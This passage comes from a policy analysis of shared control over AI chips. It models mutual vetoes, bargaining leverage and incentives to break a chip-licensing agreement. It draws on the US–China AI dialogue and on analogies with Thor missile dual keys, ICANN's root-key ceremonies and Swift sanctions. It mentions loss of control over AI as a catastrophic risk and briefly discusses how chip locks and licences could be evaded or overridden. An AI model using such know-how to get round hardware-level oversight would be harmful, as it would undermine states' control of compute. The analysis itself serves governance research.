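A mutual veto can make B worse off. In the bottom row, A would lose only 5 units in a shutdown while B would lose 15, so A could use the threat of a shutdown against B. The veto helps whichever bloc would lose less. B should therefore care at least as much about A's stock of ungoverned chips as about the wording of the agreement. If A built up that stock until it could keep 65 units instead of 30, B's veto would become worthless even though the agreement had not changed.

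Growing dependence on AI would have the opposite effect. If the total rose from 100 to 400 units while the fallback values stayed at 30 and 5, the formula would give B 187.5 units, or 47 per cent of the total. A leader that rebuilt its economy around governed chips would give B more leverage every year.

This analysis rests on the generous assumptions that the blocs know each other's fallback values, can transfer benefits without waste, and are equally patient and skilful at bargaining. Each must also believe that the other would carry out a shutdown. If B were less patient than A, it would get less than half the gain.

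The example also assumes that A has already accepted the veto, which would reduce its 80 units a year by 17.5, to 62.5. A might still accept if it thought that an unrestrained race could end in catastrophe and that the agreement would prevent this. If the race gives A a probability p of losing everything, its 80 units are worth only 80 × (1 − p), which is less than 62.5 when p exceeds about 22 per cent. B could lower this threshold to 12.5 per cent by promising to ask for only 10 extra units, but it could break that promise once the locks were in place.

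### Would B really stop the chips?

If A refused to pay, B could keep the 20 units it already had or carry out its threat and be left with 5, so A might reasonably think B was bluffing.

However, a shutdown doesn't have to last forever. Workers on strike also lose their wages, and employers still take strikes seriously. Suppose the figures above cover one year, and that whichever bloc gives in accepts the other's terms for the rest of that year. If B stopped the chips for t weeks and A then gave in, B would end the year with

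37.5 − 32.5 × t ÷ 52.

That is more than 20 as long as the shutdown lasts less than 28 weeks. A can concede immediately and get 62.5, or hold out and hope that B gives up. If B gives up after t weeks, A ends the year with

80 − 50 × t ÷ 52.

Holding out is better for A only if B gives up within about 18 weeks. B could hold out longer than A, so if both knew these figures, A would be wise to settle before any chips stopped.

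Real governments would know much less. A might underestimate how long B could last, which could lead to a long shutdown that neither wanted. A might also resist a modest demand because giving in once would invite another next year. The calculation leaves out A's ability to retaliate with tariffs or by cutting off other supplies.

Expiring licences make the threat easier to carry out. B's officials could delay the next signature and blame a technical review, without ordering an attack or announcing a shutdown. If both blocs had to sign one common licence, the delay would also stop B's own chips. With separate licences, B's chips would run until A retaliated, which might be a few days later. That slight advantage from moving first could make separate licences more dangerous in a crisis.

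B's threat would be most credible if B thought doing nothing would be even worse. Suppose B believed A was about to finish a system that would leave B with 2 units instead of 20. B would then do better to stop everyone's chips and keep 5. MAIM relies on the same reasoning. A mutual veto might therefore protect B quite well against domination but still be a poor way to extract trade concessions.

Aarne and Petrie also mention a narrower veto, covering only new kinds of training runs or much larger deployments of existing models. Suppose that using this veto in the example would leave A with 48 units and B with 17, because A does most of the advanced work. After bargaining, B would get 34.5 units, nearly as much as the 37.5 it gets with the full veto. But B would lose only 3 units by using the narrower veto, instead of 15. The narrower veto would therefore be much more credible, if chips could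 detect a new kind of training run.

China already has a comparable power over the United States through the metals it refines. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quoted an economist at the bank Natixis who advised Beijing to negotiate and hold off on new rare-earth controls, which would wreck the two countries' trade truce. China's control of these metals had not deterred Washington from tightening its chip rules in November 2026. The threat might work better against a programme that Beijing saw as a danger to its survival.

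### A model of when states keep their word

Even without a dispute over payment, either bloc might break the agreement to win the race. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when this would be worthwhile. It has two similar blocs, and each values the continued agreement at 1. If one breaks the agreement and the other finds out, both race without restrictions. The quantities in the model are:

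- W, the value of winning the race, compared with 1 for the agreement
- p, the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both blocs, such as a great war or loss of control over AI
- q, the probability that the bloc that broke the agreement first wins, if there is no catastrophe

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement is therefore W × (1 − p) × q, and a bloc should keep the agreement if

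W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and that a race carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. A bloc then gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning exceeds 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or 74 per cent. Elsewhere they round this to 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.0125 times the status quo, so a bloc would be slightly better off racing unless the risk of catastrophe were above 11 per cent.

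Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared little about gaining more than it already had would put W close to 1, while a state that valued every additional resource equally might put it between 2 and 10. Their estimate of the risk of catastrophe is based partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume a higher figure because the survey allowed for the possibility of international cooperation and probably left out lesser disasters such as a war between great powers.

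The model uses the risk as governments perceive it, and they may not agree with the researchers. At the November summit in Shenzhen, President Trump described the technology as "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said it needed watching. The table shows how likely a bloc must be to win before it should break the agreement, for different values of winning and beliefs about the risk.

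| Value of winning | 1% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 81% | 89% | 100% | Never worth breaking |
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 51% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
| 3 | 34% | 37% | 42% | 48% |

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that whether a bloc should race depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth three times the status quo, a bloc with an even chance of winning should race at every level of risk in the table. A government that thought superintelligence would let it dominate the world might well value winning that highly.

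The model also implies that above a certain risk, a bloc should keep the agreement even if it is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1 ÷ W, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1 ÷ W. The correct threshold is 33 per cent instead of 67 when winning is worth 1.5, which makes the agreement safer than their formula implies, but 67 per cent instead of 33 when winning is worth 3, which makes it less safe. They admit that the implication is unrealistic, because a bloc certain to win could slow down and make the race less dangerous.

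Some of the other assumptions favour the agreement too. Most governments would rather lose to a human rival than see everyone destroyed. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example drops from 74 per cent to 68 per cent. The model also assumes that keeping the agreement removes the danger entirely. If a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe remains under the agreement, with losing again worth 0, the threshold is 70 per cent. Together, the two changes lower it to 63 per cent.

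How much a state gains by cheating depends on how quickly its rival notices. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nuclear inspectors can schedule their visits by estimating how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. AI has no equivalent, because progress is harder to predict and computations leave no physical trace for inspectors to find later. If a state could cheat unnoticed for a year, its chance of winning might be far above 50 per cent. Evidence from the chips could reveal cheating much sooner, but only on governed chips.

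### When one bloc starts ahead

The most doubtful assumption is that the blocs are similar. With the main example's values, if A had a 90 per cent chance of winning by breaking the agreement first and B had only a 40 per cent chance, breaking it would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.22, to A and 0.54 to B. B should keep the agreement even if it sees no danger in a race, but A should break it unless it estimates the risk of catastrophe at more than 26 per cent.

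A's decision to join raises the same problem. Aarne and Petrie say that a bloc with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. If winning is worth 1.5, A would join only if the risk of catastrophe were at least about 17 per cent, well above the 10 per cent in their main example. At 10 per cent, racing is worth 1.08 to A, so it would stay out.

They suggest that the laggard, B, could offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader, A. B could concede a lot, since a race it had a 20 per cent chance of winning would be worth only 0.27 to it. But this fits poorly with the purpose of the veto, which was to let B demand concessions from A. B may have to make concessions to get A to accept the lock and hope to win them back later, and A would presumably expect that.

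The veto could help keep A in the agreement. Suppose A broke the agreement, and B noticed and tried to stop A's chips, with a 50 per cent chance of success. If a successful shutdown reduced A's chance of winning from 90 to 50 per cent, A's overall chance of winning would be 70 per cent. Breaking the agreement would then be worth about 0.95, slightly less than keeping it. A could make breaking it the better option by first building enough ungoverned chips, so B would want inspectors in A's factories as well as a key.

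### How far apart the United States and China are

The estimates in *The Open-Weight Paradox* give the United States about five times China's GPU-cluster performance. Counting only these two countries, that is a split of 83 to 17, close to the 80–20 split in the bargaining example. If China's computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach the present American level in about 21 months, but American computing power would also have grown by then.

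These figures don't measure how good each country's chips or AI models are. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He was explaining why Chinese companies had ordered so few H200s, still the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence. His estimate is vague, and he had reason to present American policy as a success. But China's continued reliance on foreign chipmaking machines also suggests a long delay.

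The gap in models is probably smaller than the gap in chips, and harder to measure in years. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, but his statement included no measure of that lead. Chinese developers can partly make up for their shortage of chips, as DeepSeek did, but they would still be at a disadvantage in running a good model for hundreds of millions of people or using many copies of it for research.

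For a mutual veto, the fallback values would matter more than these totals. The United States has a huge stock of ungoverned chips that would keep working after a shutdown, so a veto that covered only new chips would initially give China very little. China's veto would gain value only as governed chips replaced the American stock. China also has ungoverned chips and a growing chip industry.

### What came of the US–China dialogue

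The two governments have started to discuss AI directly, though not shared control of chips. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described candid exchanges during trade consultations in September. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks in the United States and agreed to create a special channel for communicating about major AI incidents (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). After Trump and Xi met, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the White House had announced the new dialogue would meet by November.

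Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten its chip rules. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reported no major breakthrough.

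Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or who would check compliance. They would still have to define a major operation and decide how much human involvement is enough.

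This understanding resembles a weak sovereignty guarantee. It limits how each country may use AI in war but not how far ahead either may get, and Bessent stressed that it would not affect their competition. As the leader, the United States has good reason to like those terms. Aarne and Petrie suggest that flexHEG devices might one day prove that a military drone keeps a human in control, but Bessent described no requirement for such proof.

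Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. He said in an interview, covered in The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, that both leaders wanted AI regulation for safety and would work on reasonable rules together. Yet in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A licence that let Beijing stop American data centres would be very hard to reconcile with that. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to Washington directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

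The governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced. The incident channel could still be useful. If one government detected a rogue AI system in the other's data centres, it could quickly warn the other government, which would then decide for itself whether to stop the chips.

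## Shared control in nuclear missiles, internet naming and bank messaging

Governments, companies and private volunteers have shared control of powerful systems for decades, though the United States and China have not agreed to share control of any AI chips. British and American officers each held a key to the Thor nuclear missiles that stood in England from the late 1950s until 1963. Since 2010, groups of key holders have had to meet in person before anyone can use the key that protects the internet's naming system. Banks around the world jointly own Swift, the network that carries their payment messages.

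Writers on AI have compared shared keys to the locks on nuclear weapons, and Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium. The records of Thor, the internet's root key and Swift are not about AI, so they offer only analogies for chips. These analogies are useful because they show what happened to shared keys or votes when someone else controlled the supply or the law.

### The two keys to the Thor missiles

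Under an agreement of February 1958, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, each with a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) explains that a Royal Air Force officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each officer received orders through his own country's chain of command. A nuclear strike required both keys, so either government could prevent one alone, as a blocking group of one member.

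The United States supplied the missiles but kept control of the warheads, as the McMahon Act, an American law, required. Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* adds that American officials had also wanted their own servicemen to run the sites, which was awkward for a British government under political pressure at home. In the end, the RAF provided the crews.

American control of the warheads weakened once the missiles had to be ready quickly. The original plan was to store the warheads apart from the missiles and fit them only in a crisis. Twigge and Scott report that fitting them would have taken 57 hours if they were stored at the Lakenheath air base and 24 hours if they were at the main missile bases. With the warheads already fitted, the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 officials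 decided to fit the warheads permanently.

Christian Herter, the US Secretary of State, was warned that it would then be hard to claim exclusive American custody, because the only real control was possession of one firing key. Britain could make the same claim because it held the other key. A chip supplier faces a similar choice, since it has far more control over chips it keeps at home and rents out than over chips it ships abroad with a lock.

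The lock also had faults. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. Engineers fixed the fault, but Britain later learned that a certain combination of accidents could previously have launched many American missiles at once. One launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

Only one American took part in each launch, alongside a British crew. Twigge and Scott therefore think it is "perhaps not impossible" that a crew could have armed its missiles without American permission, but virtually inconceivable that anyone could have overridden the British veto. Britain had the stronger veto because the missiles were on its territory, although the two vetoes were formally equal. A state with governed chips in its data centres would likewise have the stronger veto, since it would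 have the best opportunity to attack their locks.

### What Britain's veto did not cover

Britain wanted a say in American nuclear decisions long before Thor. In 1950 President Truman assured Prime Minister Attlee that he would not use the atomic bomb without consulting Britain unless the United States was under attack, but he refused to put this in writing. In 1952 the two governments announced that any emergency use of American bases in Britain would be a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time" (National Security Archive, 2005). That wording allowed Washington to act alone if time was short. President Eisenhower kept the exception in 1958 and would not accept a British veto over American nuclear forces, even those stationed in Britain (National Security Archive, 2005).

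The Thor agreement had a similar phrase about circumstances, but a president could not have relied on it to launch a Thor alone, because a British officer also had to turn his key. For the American bombers in Britain, London had only the promise. The best argument for shared keys from the Thor case is that a physical lock protected Britain where the wording of an agreement might not have.

However, the lock protected Britain only from the misuse of Thor. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had an estimated 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, and the 60 Thors were equivalent to just over 1 per cent of that number. Britain's military chiefs expected to hear from Washington before it attacked Cuba, but thought this might be "information rather than consultation". Such an attack could have started a war in Europe, and Britain's keys could not have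 prevented it. A Chinese veto that covered only new American chips would have the same weakness.

Prime Minister Macmillan instead offered to immobilise the missiles under United Nations supervision if that would help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accept a standstill in Cuba. President Kennedy wasn't interested, and Macmillan didn't go ahead. The head of the Foreign Office had warned that if Britain asked for more time to arrange a summit, Kennedy would conclude that it "wanted to chicken out". A key holder that depends on its partner for protection may be reluctant to use even the powers it has.

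The keys also controlled only the launch itself. Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, the head of RAF Bomber Command, had 59 of the 60 missiles made ready to launch within 15 minutes, apparently without consulting the Americans. An agreement on AI could have a similar gap if states needed joint approval to start a training run but each could assemble the chips, data and staff on its own.

Neither government ever had to refuse to turn its key, so nobody knows how well the arrangement would have survived a dispute. It ended because Britain's Defence Committee decided in July 1962 to retire Thor, which the defence minister considered expensive and unsuitable for striking back after a Soviet attack. The United States had agreed to pay for maintenance for five years, after which Britain would have had to take over both the cost and the support, according to Atomic Archive's *PGM-17 Thor Nuclear Missile*.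 Britain could give up the missiles fairly easily because it had its own force of nuclear bombers. The last Thors went out of service in August 1963, about four years after the first became operational.

### How seven people use the internet's root key

When someone types a web address, a computer called a resolver looks up the matching numerical address. The search starts from the root zone, a file that lists the operators of every top-level domain, such as .com, .br or .ru. A forged answer could send people to a criminal's copy of their bank's website, so a chain of digital signatures, beginning with the root key, lets resolvers check the answers. ICANN (2026), the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, warns that lookups may fail on systems that don't recognise the current key.

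An affiliate of ICANN called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds the root key. PTI uses it to sign the keys of Verisign, an American company, and Verisign uses those to sign the root zone itself. The signing takes place at a ceremony, usually four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people:

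1. An administrator and a witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, each with a different role, give access to the signing device and to the deposit boxes.
3. Three of seven "crypto officers" use their own physical keys to open the boxes and take out the material that activates the device.
4. The device signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next three months.

The device contains the whole key and the officers only share access to it, so this isn't a threshold signature. The backup is closer to one, because any five of seven other people can combine their shares to reconstruct the key that decrypts it. The numbers are unchanged in PTI's 2025 edition of the practice statement.

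A signature needs three of the seven crypto officers, so five would have to stay away to prevent one. But each safe-controller role has only two holders, one of whom must take part, so two people in the same role could also block a ceremony by refusing, fewer than the 3-of-7 rule suggests.

PTI chose these combinations to make a dishonest group very unlikely. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. If the one administrator, the one witness and at least one person in each safe-controller role must also be dishonest, the chance falls to about 1 in 11 million, below PTI's target of one in a million.

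The calculation assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for bribery or greed, but not for a court order. PTI is in Los Angeles and its practice statement is subject to Californian law, so a single order could cover both its managers and its safes. If five states shared a chip-licensing key but kept all the signing equipment in one country, they would have the same weakness.

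Signatures made with the root key also expire, as an operating licence does. Each lasts 21 days, and a new one takes over about every 10 days. PTI must hold each ceremony at least 33 days before the three-month period it covers. If the key holders refused to attend, the existing signatures would last about 11 days into the new period, so the parties would have 44 days after the missed deadline to settle their dispute before resolvers began to reject answers. This would affect everyone's resolvers, much as Buterin's soft pause would stop everyone's chips.

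A ceremony with witnesses and safes works for a signature that everybody shares, such as Buterin's weekly one, but would be far too slow for Petrie's separate licences.

### Who controls the names and the rules

The crypto officers have no say over what is in the root zone. To delete Brazil's domain, PTI's staff would process the change, and Verisign would make it and sign the new file with a key that an earlier ceremony had approved. Neither would need to ask the officers. PTI's procedure protects Brazil, because PTI acts on requests from the domains' operators and checks that each request is genuine.

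The officers don't control the procedure either. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can amend the practice statement, and it alone decides which amendments are important enough to require notice. In April 2020, early in the pandemic, the committee added exceptions for disasters to the normal procedure and provided for extra signatures. The changes were sensible, but they show that a 3-of-7 rule for using a key doesn't give the seven officers any power to keep that rule.

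Until 2016 the US Commerce Department also authorised changes to the root zone, which Verisign maintained under an agreement with the government. On 1 October 2016 the government's role in operating the root key ended and PTI took over. Verisign now maintains the zone under a contract with ICANN.

This ended Washington's routine power to approve or refuse changes, which matters to any country that feared losing its domain in a dispute with the United States. But ICANN, PTI and Verisign remained in the United States, where Congress and the courts can still give them orders.

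ICANN can replace the root key on systems already in use, a clear advantage over a key fixed in silicon. It switched to a new key on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS, relays ICANN's report that the change went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports of problems on some systems.

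Even here a supplier had some influence. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes how ICANN had to abandon an earlier replacement key and change vendors because support for the hardware that held the key was ending. ICANN could switch because another company made suitable devices. The problem would be much harder to solve if only one company made them.

### Ukraine's request to remove Russia's domains

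On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN by letter to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, have the security certificates for websites in them revoked, and shut down root servers in Russia. Marby (2022), then ICANN's chief executive, refused two days later.

He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its mission did not extend to punitive action, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. He also argued that "no one actor" can control the internet or shut it down, as quoted in The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand*.

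Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* suggests that Ukraine may have misunderstood ICANN's powers. That seems right about the certificates, which other organisations issue, and about the root servers, which 12 separate organisations run. It is less convincing about the domains, because PTI and Verisign could technically have removed .ru from the root zone without any crypto officer. ICANN's procedures and its view of its mission protected Russia.

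ICANN also had a practical reason not to delete .ru. Russian internet providers could have switched their resolvers to another copy of the root zone that still included it, and other governments might have done the same in case their own domains were next. Resolver operators choose to trust ICANN's key, and if ICANN abuses its position, they can stop checking signatures or trust a different key.

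The owner of a governed chip would have no such choice, because the lock is designed to reject every other key. A body that licensed chips would therefore have less to fear from its users than ICANN does. For it to be as restrained as ICANN was in 2022, its rules would have to require that restraint, because users could not threaten to leave.

It is also unclear what ICANN would have done if the US government had made the request. Ukraine had no legal authority over ICANN. An American law ordering ICANN to remove a domain would have tested its independence much more severely.

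### Who cut Iran's banks off from Swift

Swift began in 1973 as a replacement for telex. It is a cooperative owned by its member banks, which elect its board. Banks use it to send one another secure payment instructions, but it doesn't hold or move money. A bank without it finds international business slow and difficult. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight of Swift, together with the central banks of other large economies, including the US Federal Reserve. They mainly try to keep the network safe and reliable, largely through persuasion.

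Control of Swift, the bank messaging network, is more widely shared than in any system proposed for AI chips, yet this didn't protect Iran. On 15 March 2012 the European Union prohibited companies such as Swift from serving Iranian banks under EU sanctions. All 27 member governments had approved the decision in writing, according to EUbusiness' *SWIFT to cut services for Iran firms blacklisted by EU*. The banks, which numbered about 30 according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012), lost access two days later. Mondaq's *EU Decision Leads to SWIFT Disconnect of Iranian Financial Institutions* notes that this was the first time Swift had cut off banks.

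Swift (2012) called the cut-off "extraordinary and unprecedented" but said that, as a Belgian company, it had to comply. Once the law required the cut-off, the members' votes were irrelevant. American politicians had also been pressing for it, and a bill in the US Senate would have allowed sanctions against Swift itself. FDD (2012), an American advocacy group that favours pressure on Iran, applauded the decision. But Europe and the United States wanted the same thing in 2012, so we can't tell from this case which of them had more power over Swift.

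Iranian banks returned to the Swift network in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement and began to restore American sanctions. The EU still supported the agreement and forbade European companies to comply with the restored sanctions. The US Treasury Secretary warned that Swift could face sanctions itself if it kept serving the Iranian banks on Washington's list. In November Swift suspended some of them without any order from the EU, calling the step regrettable but necessary for the stability of the wider financial system.

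Washington could get its way at Swift without a majority of the votes, because Swift's largest members need access to dollars, which American authorities can take away. Every member had the same vote as before, but few could risk using it against the United States. Farrell and Newman use Swift as one of their main examples of weaponised interdependence.

A body that licensed AI chips could come under similar pressure. Suppose five states share the key, a licence needs three signatures, and the United States wants to stop the chips in a Gulf data centre. It must persuade two others not to sign. If it can threaten Japan and the EU with the loss of next year's chips, they may refuse to sign even if they don't object to the data centre. They could make threats in return, since Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chipmaking machines. The threshold would determine how many keyholders the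 United States had to threaten, but the result would depend on which side could do without the other's supplies for longer.

Swift and ICANN both consider themselves neutral, but they responded differently to the war in Ukraine in 2022. On 2 March, the day ICANN refused Ukraine's request, the EU ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian banks, and Swift complied. The EU had legal authority over Swift, while no government with authority over ICANN gave it a comparable order.

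### Why chips are harder to share

The three systems differ from licensed chips in what happens when nobody acts, how easily users can leave, and how long the equipment stays useful.

| System | If the key holders or members do nothing | What users can do without them | How long the equipment stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor missiles | The missiles stay on the ground | Britain could rely on its bombers | About four years in service |
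| Internet root key | Signatures expire and many lookups fail | Operators can stop checking signatures or trust another key | Indefinitely, with updates |
| Swift | Existing members keep sending messages | Banks can use other channels, with more delay and expense | Indefinitely, with updates |
| Chips with operating licences | The chips stop | Very little, unless they can defeat the lock | A few years at the leading edge |

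The most important difference between these systems and AI chips is how quickly they become outdated. The root zone will be as useful to Brazil in five years as it is today, whatever any other country has by then. A bank in São Paulo doesn't need a faster kind of payment message every two years to keep up with its rivals. Once a country has access to these systems, its main concern is keeping it, and shared keys or neutral rules can help.

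A country that uses AI chips also has to keep buying them. If the supply cut-off in the earlier calculation lasted four years, about as long as Thor was in service, the rival would have about 39 times as much computing power (2.5⁴).

Thor is the closest of the three cases to AI chips, because Britain depended on American missiles, warheads and maintenance. But an old missile that still worked could destroy a city however many newer ones the United States had, while old chips may keep a hospital running but are a poor substitute for new ones in a race to develop better AI. Britain also had its own bombers, whereas most countries that buy AI chips have no chip industry of their own.

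New chips are also scarce, and a chip that goes to one buyer is unavailable to others. When ICANN introduced its new root key in October, it could publish the public half to everyone at almost no cost. States that copied the root key's ceremonies for AI chips would still need a rule for dividing up each new generation of chips, which ICANN has never needed for its keys.
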